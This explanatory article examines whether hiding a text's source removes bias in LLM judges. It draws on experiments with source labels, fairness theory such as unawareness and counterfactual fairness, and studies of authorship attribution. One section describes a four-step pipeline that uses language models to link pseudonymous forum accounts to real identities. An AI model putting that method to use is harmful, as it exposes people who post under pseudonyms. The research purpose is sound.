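# Whether hiding source identity from a model's reasoning can remove source-driven bias

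## What is source-driven bias, and what does it mean to hide the source?

Source-driven bias occurs when a language model judges a text differently because of who or what produced it, although the model was asked about something else, such as whether an argument holds up. The source may be a person, a social group, a publisher, another model, the user or the judging model itself. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of writing to predict the next word or word fragment, and chatbots answer questions by repeating that prediction. Companies and researchers also use these models to grade essays, screen job applications and compare the answers of other models. A model used this way is called an LLM (large language model) judge.

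In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) gave DeepSeek Reasoner, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a paragraph arguing that Taiwan is a sovereign state and asked how far it agreed. The model's answer was 85% when the prompt described the author as "a person", but 0% when the same paragraph was attributed to "a person from China". Its short explanation also changed, from mainly discussing the coherence of the argument to citing the expectation that a Chinese person would hold to the One-China Principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China.

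### The experiment behind the case

The two University of Zurich researchers first had four models write short position statements on 24 contested topics, including vaccination mandates, climate policy, the structure of healthcare systems and the war in Ukraine. Each model wrote 50 statements per topic, for a total of 4,800. The same four models then rated every statement from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement) under ten conditions. In nine, the prompt included a source label explicitly attributing the text to a person (with no nationality given, or from France, China or the US), an unspecified LLM, or one of the four models by name. In the tenth, the blind condition, the researchers left the label out. This produced 192,000 ratings in total.

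Models had written all the statements, so most of the labels were false. The design depends on this, because a source swap changes only the stated source and leaves the text the same. Any difference in the rating must therefore come from the label or from chance.

The figures describe models that are now about two years old: Mistral Large (November 2024), xAI's Grok 2 (December 2024 version), DeepSeek Reasoner (the R1 release, January 2025) and OpenAI's o3-mini (January 2025). The preprint appeared in May 2025, and *Science Advances* published a later version on 7 November 2025 as *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, with the same counts and main findings.

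Without labels, the four models largely agreed with one another's statements. Average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rater and author, and mostly near 95%. Taiwan's sovereignty was the clear exception among the topics. All four models gave statements lower ratings when they were attributed to "a person from China" than without a label. Averaged over all topics, DeepSeek Reasoner's ratings fell the most, by 6.2 percentage points. On the three topics in politics and international relations (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza), ratings fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14.2 for Grok 2, 4.5 for Mistral and 2.6 for o3-mini, though the fall for Mistral was not statistically significant.

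Those averages combine topics with very different results. DeepSeek Reasoner's ratings fell by 23.2 points on Ukraine and rose by 1.2 on Gaza, which implies a fall of about 51 points on Taiwan. On environmental topics, Germani and Spitale saw no effect from the Chinese label. Among the information policy topics, only media freedom showed a clear effect. DeepSeek Reasoner rated a defence of the free press at 95% when it came from "a person" and at 20% when it came from "a person from China". The US label could also change ratings. Grok 2 rated a statement in favour of universal public healthcare at 95% under the neutral label and at 0% under "a person from the USA".

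Each model rated each statement once per condition, so individual pairs of ratings, such as 85% and 0%, only illustrate the effect, and the evidence for it comes from the averages. Ratings that start near 95% also have much more room to fall than to rise, which may make labels look more harmful than they would with statements the models agreed with less.

Germani and Spitale call the pattern an anti-Chinese bias, but they think it comes from the models' expectations rather than hostility. In their explanation, the models expect a person to share their country's official position and judge the statement from that position. The models therefore judge a pro-independence text from a Chinese author unfavourably, and do the same with a text supporting public healthcare from an American author. Germani and Spitale also say the behaviour could have come from developers' later training, which may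 reward a model for echoing official positions on sensitive subjects.

Michele Loi, a philosopher at the University of Milan, similarly explains the Taiwan case by the fit between the source and the position, and has tested the idea on newer models. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) summarises a preregistered study (one whose design was on public record before the data came in) that attributed the same political arguments to organisations expected to favour them and to organisations expected to oppose them. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, gave a national-security argument a mean strength of 0.359 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an American anti-war group, and 0.639 when the identical text was attributed to the College Republicans. A civil-rights argument scored 0.742 with the CODEPINK label and 0.721 with the College Republicans label. A general bias against CODEPINK would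 have lowered its scores on both arguments, so the effect of a label depends on the argument it is attached to. However, Loi notes that the study did not separate expected position from other differences between organisations, such as familiarity and credibility.

Language models do not always show source-driven bias, however. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) to rate the logic of news comments, some of which contained a fallacy. People rated the fallacious comments at 3.35 out of 5 when they were labelled as human-written, compared with 2.40 when they had no label. The models' ratings showed no significant difference between any two labels. The researchers had chosen politically neutral comments, and "human" or "AI" suggests no particular opinion about the news, so the labels had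 little to conflict with. The bias does appear on other tasks, in a different form. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) found that four models moved towards answers labelled as coming from human experts more than towards those labelled as coming from other LLMs, even when the experts' answers were wrong.

### Two measures

Any claim that a remedy has reduced the bias depends on how one measures the bias. Here f(x, s) denotes the rating a model gives to text x when the stated source is s. Researchers use two differences between these ratings to measure the bias.

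- The gap between two stated sources: f(x, s) − f(x, s′)
- The gap from the blind answer: f(x, s) − f(x, no source)

The 85-point fall in the Taiwan case is the difference between ratings under two stated sources, since the higher rating came with the label "a person", not from the blind condition. The average falls of 6.2 and 24.4 points are measured from the blind answer. Loi's study had no blind condition, so it shows that CODEPINK and the College Republicans received different scores for the same text, but not whether one label lowered the score or the other raised it.

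The measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a judge gives an unlabeled essay 70 points, and someone then adds an instruction meant to make the judge treat authors from groups A and B fairly.

| | Label A | Label B | Blind | Gap between A and B | Gaps from the blind answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the instruction | 72 | 60 | 70 | 12 | +2 and −10 |
| After the instruction | 91 | 89 | 70 | 2 | +21 and +19 |

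The instruction has almost eliminated the judge's bias as measured by the gap between labels, but has made it much worse as measured by the gap from the blind answer. The measures disagree because the gap between A and B equals A's gap from the blind answer minus B's, so a shift that raises A and B equally cancels out of the first measure but remains in the second.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) reports a similar experiment. Christian and Mazor asked GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. The hidden information was about the person being judged rather than the author of a text, but the measurement is the same.

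Christian and Mazor recorded each answer in log-odds, also called logits. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. An even chance has log-odds of 0, a 90% chance about 2.2 and a 99% chance about 4.6. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a researcher can measure how strongly it favours "yes" over "no" without asking many times and counting the replies. Log-odds also show changes too small to flip the answer.

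When the prompt included race and gender, GPT-4.1's answers differed by an average of 3.85 logits from its blind answers, which it gave without that information. A shift of that size would move a probability from 50% to about 98%. An instruction to ignore race and gender reduced most, but not all, of the differences between groups. However, the average distance from the blind answers increased, from 3.85 to 4.64 logits for GPT-4.1 and from 1.34 to 2.49 for Qwen. With the instruction, both models were also more likely to say "yes" than when blind.

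Which measure matters more depends on the decision. If two applicants compete for one post, an equal lift for both doesn't affect who gets it, so only the gap between them matters. If a bank approves every applicant above a fixed threshold, the same lift leads it to approve loans that the blind model would have refused.

Averaging signed differences can also hide large errors, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Germani and Spitale average this way, so a rise on Gaza offsets part of a fall on Ukraine. Christian and Mazor average the sizes of the differences, so rises and falls don't cancel out.

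The blind answer is a baseline and need not be correct. Compared with the labels "a person" and "an LLM", the blind condition produced slightly lower ratings for o3-mini and slightly higher ratings for the other three models, but the ratings don't show which answer is correct. When the source is evidence about the claim, as with testimony that nobody can check, the blind answer may even be worse.

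### Five ways to hide a source

The University of Zurich's news article on the study, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, suggests running the same question twice, once with the source and once without. This can detect the bias in a particular case, but removing it is a different task. "Hiding the source" can refer to at least five procedures, which act at different points between the text and the answer. The Taiwan statement can serve as the example for all of them.

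The easiest approach is to tell the model to ignore the source. The words "written by a person from China" stay in the prompt, so this works only if the model can set aside information it already has. Christian and Mazor compare this with hindsight bias in people, who find it hard to reconstruct what they would have thought before they learned a fact. Their experiment distinguishes between telling a model to ignore a fact and actually removing it, so that a fresh copy of the model never receives it.

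A second procedure keeps the source out of the model's written reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a developer can ask or train a model not to mention the source there. The label again remains in the input. In the Taiwan case, the researchers could see what had gone wrong because the explanation cited the author's nationality. A model barred from mentioning nationality might rate the statement fairly, or it might still answer 0% and criticize the argument instead.

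Most people use "blind review" to mean deleting the label. The prompt omits the phrase about the author and gives the model only the topic and the statement. The Zurich experiment used this method in its blind condition, which rules out any direct effect of the deleted words.

Rewriting the style goes further by changing the text itself. A person or another model paraphrases the statement so that its vocabulary, dialect and phrasing no longer reveal who wrote it. The paraphrase has to preserve the argument, because the judge must assess it, so any hint of the author in the opinions remains.

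Finally, training changes the model rather than the text. Developers adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it gives the same answer regardless of the source label. The source can then stay visible, and developers hope it no longer affects the model's judgement.

A blind condition removes the label but may leave source cues, which are any other features of a text that could let a reader infer its source, such as word choice, dialect, a mention of a hobby, or the opinions themselves. Researchers who study fairness in automated decisions call withholding a characteristic "unawareness" and call the features that can stand in for it "proxies". Current models can pick up such cues. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report that the best models name the right company for 98% of unlabelled texts written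 by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The same doubt applies to the blind ratings in the Zurich experiment. On Taiwan's sovereignty, with no label in the prompt, DeepSeek Reasoner gave its own statements an average of 91.7% and Grok 2's 56.3%. Grok 2 may have taken positions that DeepSeek Reasoner rates lower, in which case the difference reflects a judgement of content, not source bias. Or something in the wording may have marked the statements as another model's work. A source swap changes only the label, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations when the prompt has no label.

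## Why can a source still have an effect after its label is removed?

Researchers who study automated lending, hiring and advertising worked on this problem before companies used language models as judges. They were concerned with a person's race or sex rather than the author of a text, but the simplest remedy was also to hide the characteristic from the decision-maker. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) formally defines this policy, called unawareness. Let A be the protected attribute (the characteristic that should not count), X everything else the decision-maker observes, and Ŷ the prediction or decision. An algorithm satisfies unawareness if it does not explicitly use A, so any rule of the form Ŷ = g(X) qualifies.

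For a judge of texts, A is the source and X is the text, so every blind condition meets the definition. But the definition restricts only the inputs, so X can still reveal a lot about A, and g can use that information in any way.

### Redundant encoding

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call the policy "fairness through blindness" and argue that it often fails to hide anything, because other data about a person tend to reveal the same fact. They call this redundant encoding, and the decision-maker may not know it exists. In their example, deleting the fields for sex and "interested in men/women" from a Facebook profile almost certainly does not hide that a man is gay, because an earlier study had found a way to predict this from the stated preferences of his male friends. Lenders can likewise practise redlining, which means refusing or limiting services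 to neighbourhoods whose residents are mostly poor or people of color, without any record of an applicant's race.

Dwork and colleagues also describe a case in which not knowing a person's group causes the error. Suppose one group steers its most talented students towards science and engineering and its less talented ones towards finance, while the rest of the population does the opposite. A recruiter who looks for talent among finance students without knowing this will pick the wrong members of the first group. A judge of essays could make the same mistake. If one school teaches students to open with their conclusion and another teaches them to build up to it, a judge that treats an early conclusion as a sign of clear thinking will misjudge the second school's students unless it is told where they studied. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*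 (2025) notes a related criticism, that withholding the attribute can make predictions less accurate for every group.

Large datasets usually contain redundant information. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small statistical correlation with being female in the United States. A single visit is weak evidence of a person's gender, but a browsing history contains many such signals, and together they can identify gender fairly well. If developers remove gender from the data and retrain the classifier, it will tend to infer gender from the remaining features and make essentially the same decisions.

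That last step does not carry over directly to a language model used as a judge. Deleting a name from a prompt does not retrain the model, so the model does not learn a substitute for the name. It will react to the remaining cues only if its earlier training linked them to a source or to a judgement. Redundant encoding therefore makes an effect possible after the label is removed, but experiments are needed to show whether the effect occurs in a given model.

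### How weak cues combine

The arithmetic of weak proxies follows from Bayes' rule, which states how evidence should change a belief. Suppose a text comes from either group A or group B, and the two are equally likely at the start, so the odds are 1 to 1. A cue that is twice as common in A's texts as in B's doubles the odds in favour of A. After one such cue they are 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If the text contains five, and the cues are independent of one another within each group, the odds are

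1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 to 1,

or 32/33, about 97%. None of the cues would have settled the matter alone.

The spellings "colour", "favour" and "honour" all come from one habit, so they are not independent evidence of a text's source, and a reader who has seen the first learns little from the other two. The correct calculation multiplies the odds of a given source by each new cue's likelihood ratio, given the cues already seen.

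| Relation between the five cues | Odds for group A | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each doubling the odds | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| Overlapping: the first doubles the odds, each later one multiplies them by 1.2 | 4.1 to 1 | 81% |
| Fully redundant: the later four add nothing | 2 to 1 | 67% |

Correlated clues can also reveal more together than they do separately. The spelling "colour" suggests that a writer is not American, and "tire" for the part of a wheel suggests that the writer is not British, so the two together suggest a Canadian.

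The 97% applies only when all five cues point to the same source, and in most texts some cues conflict. Recoverability, the accuracy of such guesses over all texts, is therefore lower. If each cue appears in two thirds of A's texts and one third of B's, a reader who follows the majority of five independent cues is right 79% of the time. With 25 such cues, the figure is 96%. An essay of several hundred words has far more than 25 features, although many of them overlap.

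### Treating similar cases similarly

If nobody can remove every cue, one alternative is to constrain the decisions instead of the inputs. Dwork and colleagues propose that a decision procedure should treat similar individuals similarly, and they state the condition as

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

Here x and y are two individuals, and Mx is the set of probabilities that the procedure M assigns to the possible outcomes for x. The function d measures how different x and y are for the task, and D measures how different their outcome probabilities are. Their outcome probabilities must not differ by more than x and y do.

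Suppose a judge is grading essays on their arguments, and two essays make the same argument, one in standard English and one in a regional dialect. If d counts only the argument, the distance between the essays is 0, and the condition requires the judge to give both the same chance of passing. A judge that passes them with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 violates the condition by 0.3, whether or not it saw a name. A judge that gives every essay the same grade would satisfy the condition but be useless, so Dwork and colleagues look for the procedure that best serves the decision-maker among those that meet the condition.

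The difficulty is choosing d, because somebody has to decide that the argument counts and dialect does not. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose the measure or a civil rights organisation to propose one, in public and open to revision, rather than leaving the choice to the company making the decisions. They also call justifying the availability of such a measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) adds that even writing the measure down may be infeasible for a very large population, and the number of possible essays is practically unlimited. A marking scheme defines part of the measure, since it lists the differences that should affect a grade, but it rarely lists those that should not.

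### Three paths from source to judgement

A causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first influences the second, shows where the remaining effects come from. For a text, three arrows leave the source. It affects the label, because the author's name usually goes on the work. It affects the style, including dialect, vocabulary and sentence length. And it affects the content, since people with different lives and training know different things and argue for different positions. A further arrow runs from each of the three to the judgement:

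- source → label → judgement
- source → style → judgement
- source → content → judgement

Deleting the label blocks the top path and leaves the other two open.

A text's style can affect its mark in two ways. A judge may infer from the wording that the author belongs to some group and then mark the text as it would have with a label. Or it may mark down constructions that are common in that group's writing without identifying the group. Authors from the group lose points in both cases, so a judge that cannot name the source of a text may still treat sources unequally. A judge may also recognise the author and give the same mark regardless.

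### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues use graphs of this kind to define what a fair decision would be. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every observed X = x and A = a,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible decision y and every other value a′ that A could take. U stands for background factors that nobody observes directly and that the variables in the graph do not cause, such as a person's talent. The subscript A←a′ means that A has been set to a′, with all the consequences that follow in the causal model. Both sides concern the same person, about whom the same facts are known. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) puts the idea informally: had this person's protected attribute been different, the prediction would have stayed the same.

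Computing the right-hand side takes three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. Kusner and colleagues illustrate the definition with a car insurance example in which aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. To illustrate the steps with invented numbers, let a driver's taste for red be X = 2A + U, where A is 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, and U is aggressiveness. Suppose a member of the group has X = 5.

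1. Abduction: use the observations to infer the background factor. Here U = 5 − 2 = 3.
2. Action: set A to 0, leaving U at 3.
3. Prediction: work out what follows. The same driver would have had X = 3.

An insurer that charges $100 per point of X never sees anyone's race, yet it charges this driver $500 instead of $300. The driver's accident risk depends on U and is the same in both worlds. Kusner and colleagues prove that in a linear case like this one, a regression on car colour alone is unfair, and that adding race makes it fair because the regression then subtracts race's contribution to the colour. This result depends on the causal graph, and adding race does not make the regression fair when race also affects the recorded outcome, as with arrests in neighbourhoods that the police patrol more heavily.

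It is safer to use only inputs that the protected attribute does not influence. Kusner and colleagues show that a predictor restricted to such inputs is counterfactually fair, but they warn that many problems have few of them. A text has almost none, because its author chose everything except perhaps the assigned topic and the word limit.

They also tested unawareness on survey data from 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from entrance exam scores and earlier grades. After fitting a causal model, they simulated the same students with a different race or sex and compared the predictions. When the simulated race changed, so did the predictions of a model that used race and sex directly. The unaware predictor, which was given neither, also changed its predictions, though it was closer to fair. Changing sex made little difference to either predictor, because sex had almost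 no effect on exam scores and grades in the fitted model. Two counterfactually fair predictors were slightly less accurate, with typical errors of 0.918 and 0.929, compared with 0.894 for the unaware predictor. The comparison assumes that the researchers' causal model is true, so it illustrates how unawareness can fail but does not measure how unfair real admissions are.

### Two counterfactuals about an author

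Applied to authorship, "what if the source had been different?" can mean two things. It may ask how the judge would have rated this same text under another name. Or it may ask how the judge would have rated the text that another author would have written. With f(x, s) again as the rating of text x under the label s, let x′ be the text that the author would have produced as a member of the other group, s′. The full difference between the two worlds splits exactly into two parts:

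f(x, s) − f(x′, s′) = [f(x, s) − f(x, s′)] + [f(x, s′) − f(x′, s′)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the label while keeping the text the same. The second is the effect of changing the text under the same label, so it includes every effect of the source that comes through style and content. A source swap measures only the first bracket, because it leaves the text unchanged. If a judge ignores names but takes 8 points off any essay in a certain dialect, a source swap will show a gap of 0, even though authors who write in that dialect still lose 8 points. Hiding the label makes the first bracket zero, but the second can be as large as before.

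Social scientists have long used the same design. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly put Black-sounding or white-sounding names on résumés and sent them to employers. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Kusner and colleagues interpret experiments like this as changing one aspect of race, such as how others perceive it. The Zurich experiment on Taiwan is similar. It gives strong evidence that the words "a person from China" lowered ratings, but no evidence about how the models would treat an unlabelled essay by a Chinese author.

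The second counterfactual is much harder to test because nobody can observe x′. A researcher following the three steps would infer from the essay what the author knew and how much effort they put in, change the author's group, and then work out what they would have written. Kusner and colleagues concede that the equations needed are in general impossible to falsify, even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations. A language model could rewrite the essay as another author might have written it, but the result would depend on the model's assumptions about the group.

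### Which paths are acceptable?

Full counterfactual fairness may also be too strict. It requires the same rating for x and x′ even if x′ would have contained a better argument, but a judge of arguments should rate a better argument higher. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) therefore separates acceptable routes of influence from unacceptable ones.

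Their starting point is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjusting for department their admission rate was slightly higher. Anyone who regards the choice of department as a legitimate reason for the difference is treating it as what Kilbertus and colleagues call a resolving variable: something the protected attribute influences in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. Their proxy is a feature that the attribute also influences but that should have no effect on the decision, such as a name. A predictor R shows no proxy discrimination if, for any two values p and p′ of the proxy P,

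P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)).

The notation do(P = p) means that someone sets the proxy to p, as in an experiment, instead of finding cases where it happens to be p.

For an essay judge, the quality of the argument would be a resolving variable and a dialect marker would be a proxy. A researcher can then test whether the equation holds by changing the dialect, keeping the argument the same and comparing the ratings. This test doesn't require imagining the author as a different person, which Kilbertus and colleagues give as a reason for working with proxies.

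They also prove that unawareness, or withholding the proxy from the predictor, avoids proxy discrimination if the proxy has no influence on the other features the predictor uses. A source label meets this condition because changing the name on a finished essay does not change its text. Deleting the label therefore completely removes the label's own influence. Dialect does not meet the condition, because changing it also changes sentence length and how fluent the writing seems, and the judge still sees both.

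These classifications are judgements about what is fair, which data cannot settle. Kilbertus's later thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), describes them as deliberate decisions that depend on the situation. For example, spelling is central to a spelling test but irrelevant to whether an argument about tax policy holds up. Even a better argument may reflect better schooling, to which some groups had less access. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) makes the same point about study time and earlier health care, which seem reasonable to use but can depend on a protected attribute. Some features, such as an anecdote about cricket, will remain unclassified. Kilbertus and colleagues distinguish a sceptical view, which treats every influence of the source as suspect until someone justifies it, from a benevolent view, which allows every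 influence that does not pass through a known proxy. The anecdote's influence would be suspect under the first view and allowed under the second.

Hiding the source makes it harder to act on any of these decisions. Suppose an essay's polish reflects both the quality of its argument and the author's background. In the linear example Kilbertus and colleagues work through, a judge that does not know the source can remove the influence of background only by ignoring polish, which also discards what polish reveals about the argument. If the judge knows the source, it can subtract the part of polish due to background and keep the rest.

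### Can a social category be a cause?

All of this assumes that it makes sense to change someone's group while leaving the rest of the person the same. Many philosophers and social scientists doubt it. Causal models require modularity, which means that one can change a single variable and trace the effects to it alone. But if race is a social construct, as these critics hold, then names, neighbourhoods and schools are part of what race is, not just effects of it. Mossé and colleagues illustrate the problem with a résumé that lists the name Jamal and a degree from Howard University, a historically Black university. If we change the applicant's race to white but keep both entries, they no longer mean the same thing to an employer. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) concludes that a diagram with race as a single, separable node rests on a mistaken theory of what race is. *The Use and Misuse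 of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), by Kasirzadeh and Smart, argues that social categories usually cannot be changed in the way the method requires.

Dialect raises the same difficulty for texts. If speaking a dialect is part of belonging to a community, there may be no clear answer to what the same author would have written as a member of a different community.

Defenders of causal models have several replies. Kusner and colleagues treat "changing race" as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible alone even if nobody could make them all at once. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute recommends stating when the imagined change happens and what exactly it alters. For example, being born into another group has different effects from having an employer misread one's group at an interview. In the most developed reply, Mossé and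 colleagues compare race to the colour red for a bird trained to peck at red things. A red object is always a particular shade, such as crimson or scarlet, and it cannot become blue without changing shade, but the bird still pecks because the object is red. Similarly, they model race as a summary of lower-level features, so changing race means changing some of those features.

This reply answers the charge of incoherence but leaves open which features belong in the summary. Mossé and colleagues accept that different choices will lead to different verdicts about whether discrimination occurred. Researchers who test a judge for bias against a group of authors therefore need to say whether they changed a name, a set of dialect markers or the whole text.

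The problem is smaller when the source is another language model. A researcher can give two models the same prompt and collect both texts, so there is an actual x′ to compare, at least on average over many prompts. DeepSeek Reasoner's blind ratings of its own statements on Taiwan and Grok 2's allow this comparison. To separate the effects of style and content, a researcher would need pairs of statements that make the same argument in different styles.

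## Can models tell who wrote an unlabelled text, and does it change their answers?

Showing that a model can work out the source of an unlabelled text does not prove that the source changes its answers. Most experiments measure only one of the two.

### Naming an individual

The best models can now often pick out a text's author from everyone who writes in public, which is the hardest version of the task. Desai and colleagues gave models a single human-written text and asked who wrote it, without providing a list of candidates, writing samples or web access. Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, correctly named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews written for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had ever been public, so the model could not have memorised the answers. On texts published after its training data ended, it correctly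 named the reviewer for 78% of reviews from Nature journals and the username behind 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year. When it reported at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time.

These successes depend on how much of an author's writing the model has already seen. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it rated very familiar, 20% of those by authors it rated moderately familiar, and none of the 91 by authors it rated unfamiliar. Extra reasoning helps mainly with authors who are slightly familiar to the model. Between the lowest and highest reasoning effort, Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 8% to 38% for Reddit users it rated a little familiar, but only from 88% to 89% for those it rated very familiar. Conference reviewers and heavy Reddit users write far more in public than most students or job applicants, so the headline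 figures are weak evidence of whether a model could name the author of an ordinary school essay.

The journalist Kelsey Piper ran an informal version of the test in April 2026 and described it in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Claude Opus 4.7 identified Piper from 125 words of an unpublished draft about a television series, and from a college application essay written 15 years earlier. It could not identify friends who had published little under their own names. But when Piper pasted in one friend's messages from a private chat group, the model guessed two other members of the same group. Piper attributes this to people picking up writing habits from their circle. If so, a model can name the wrong person and still be roughly right about the author's group, which is often what matters for bias.

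Model capability also makes a large difference. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) compares methods for open-source models and reports much weaker results. These models did poorly when they had only the authors' labels to go on. Samples of each author's writing, or descriptions of the author's style, consistently improved the results, but not enough for reliable attribution.

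A model's explanation of how it recognised an author is a poor guide to which cues to remove. Piper found many of the stated reasons absurd. ChatGPT said the college essay clearly came from someone who would go on to explain complex policy ideas. Desai and colleagues tested one kind of reason when they asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before AI writing became widespread. But when the researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, at most four of its 190 verdicts on who wrote the prose changed, no more than when they reran the same prompt.

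### Does style or content give the author away?

How much a paraphrase could hide depends on whether models recognise authors mainly by their style or by their facts and opinions.

The largest experiments suggest that models identify authors from a text's content. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (February 2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested whether language models could link pseudonymous accounts to real people. They began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had revealed their identities by linking to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, account handles and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to work out who the person was. It correctly identified 226 of the 338 (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Lermen and colleagues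 warn that people who link their own profiles are easier to identify than people who are trying to hide.

Web search accounts for an unknown part of that result, so the researchers also ran a test with a fixed set of candidates. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the matching accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. The procedure had four steps:

1. A language model summarised what each person had revealed about themselves.
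2. A numerical search found the 100 accounts whose summaries were most similar to the LinkedIn profile.
3. One model picked the likeliest match, and a stronger model checked it.
4. The stronger model gave a confidence score, and the researchers discarded matches below a chosen level.

Precision is the share of the system's guesses that are right, and recall is the share of all true matches that it finds. With the threshold set for 99% precision, recall was 45.1%. The similarity search alone found 4.4% of the matches, and an older method that compared lists of attributes found 0.1%. The LinkedIn summaries consisted of facts such as jobs and schools, so writing style can't have contributed much.

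Another of their tests shows that such facts identify people much better in combination. The researchers split the activity of 9,781 Reddit users into two profiles, one from the main film forum and one from smaller film forums, and kept only their views on films. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned just one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more, since a list of ten films is often close to unique.

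Academic peer review offers a test with less text and fewer candidates. In double-blind review, authors and reviewers do not know one another's names. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave two open models a paper's title and abstract and five possible authors, including the real last author. They ran the models offline and chose papers published after the models' training data ended. Earlier attempts to identify authors often relied on reference lists, because researchers tend to cite their own work, but these models saw no references.

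When the four wrong candidates worked on similar topics, Qwen2.5-72B ranked the real author first 42% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. This rose to 69% when the wrong candidates came from a range of fields. Llama 3 70B scored 40%, and 37% when the researchers used more closely matched candidates from another database. Topic therefore accounts for much of the models' accuracy. Gloire and Mitra attribute the rest to how authors frame problems, rather than to style. Their design does not fully establish this, because abstracts are in their authors' own words and the models could have picked up on the phrasing.

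The study also reports that 20 graduate researchers ranked the right author first only 11% of the time. That is worse than guessing, so it is a weak benchmark for an experienced reviewer. A reviewer who knows the field might narrow the candidates to five without help, and the model's advantage would matter most then.

A model can also identify an author by style if it has enough of their earlier writing to compare. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) built an agent on GPT-4.1 that used stylometry, the statistical study of writing style. It measured features of news articles, such as vocabulary, sentence length and punctuation, and passed the measurements to the model. In the easiest setting, the agent had 500 earlier articles by one journalist and had to identify that journalist's articles in a test set that was half theirs. Its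 F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.827 out of 1. Vocabulary measures alone gave 0.728, sentence structure and punctuation 0.620, and measures of tone 0.579.

The full system's score fell to 0.363 with ten target journalists instead of one. When the agent had to search for candidates itself, without a named target, its first guess was right for 7.8% of articles. This result depended on a database of authors and their past articles that the researchers assembled beforehand. Using web search alone, the agent included the real author in its list of 20 candidates in 1.2% of cases and identified nobody correctly.

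None of these experiments measures how much style and content each contribute to accuracy on the same texts. Lermen and colleagues call content their main signal and leave combining it with style to future work. The balance is unknown in Desai and colleagues' single-text test, since a conference review contains both a reviewer's phrasing and the objections they tend to raise.

### How a name can leave traces in a German résumé

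A text can reveal its author's gender or ethnicity even if the author has never published anything. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) studied an unusual case in which a language model itself adds the cue to the text.

The researchers started with 30 real job-matching profiles, which listed skills and preferences but no names, ages, genders or ethnicities. They paired each profile with 40 invented names: ten German and ten Turkish names for each gender. A language model then wrote a résumé in German for each of the 1,200 combinations. The 40 versions of each profile had identical qualifications, so any systematic difference in wording had to come from the name.

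The researchers then removed the names and contact details and neutralised gendered words. German job titles usually have a male and a female form, so the female *Beraterin* (consultant) became *Berater*, and both *Kaufmann* and *Kauffrau* (salesman and saleswoman) became *Kauf-mann/-frau*. They trained a simple statistical classifier to predict the gender and ethnicity of the missing name using only how often each word occurred. They tested it on profiles left out of the training data and repeated the procedure 30 times with different splits.

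| Model that wrote the résumés | Gender: accuracy | Gender: AUC | Ethnicity: accuracy | Ethnicity: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 0.900 | 50.0% | 0.499 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 0.915 | 52.1% | 0.540 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 0.754 | 50.0% | 0.503 |

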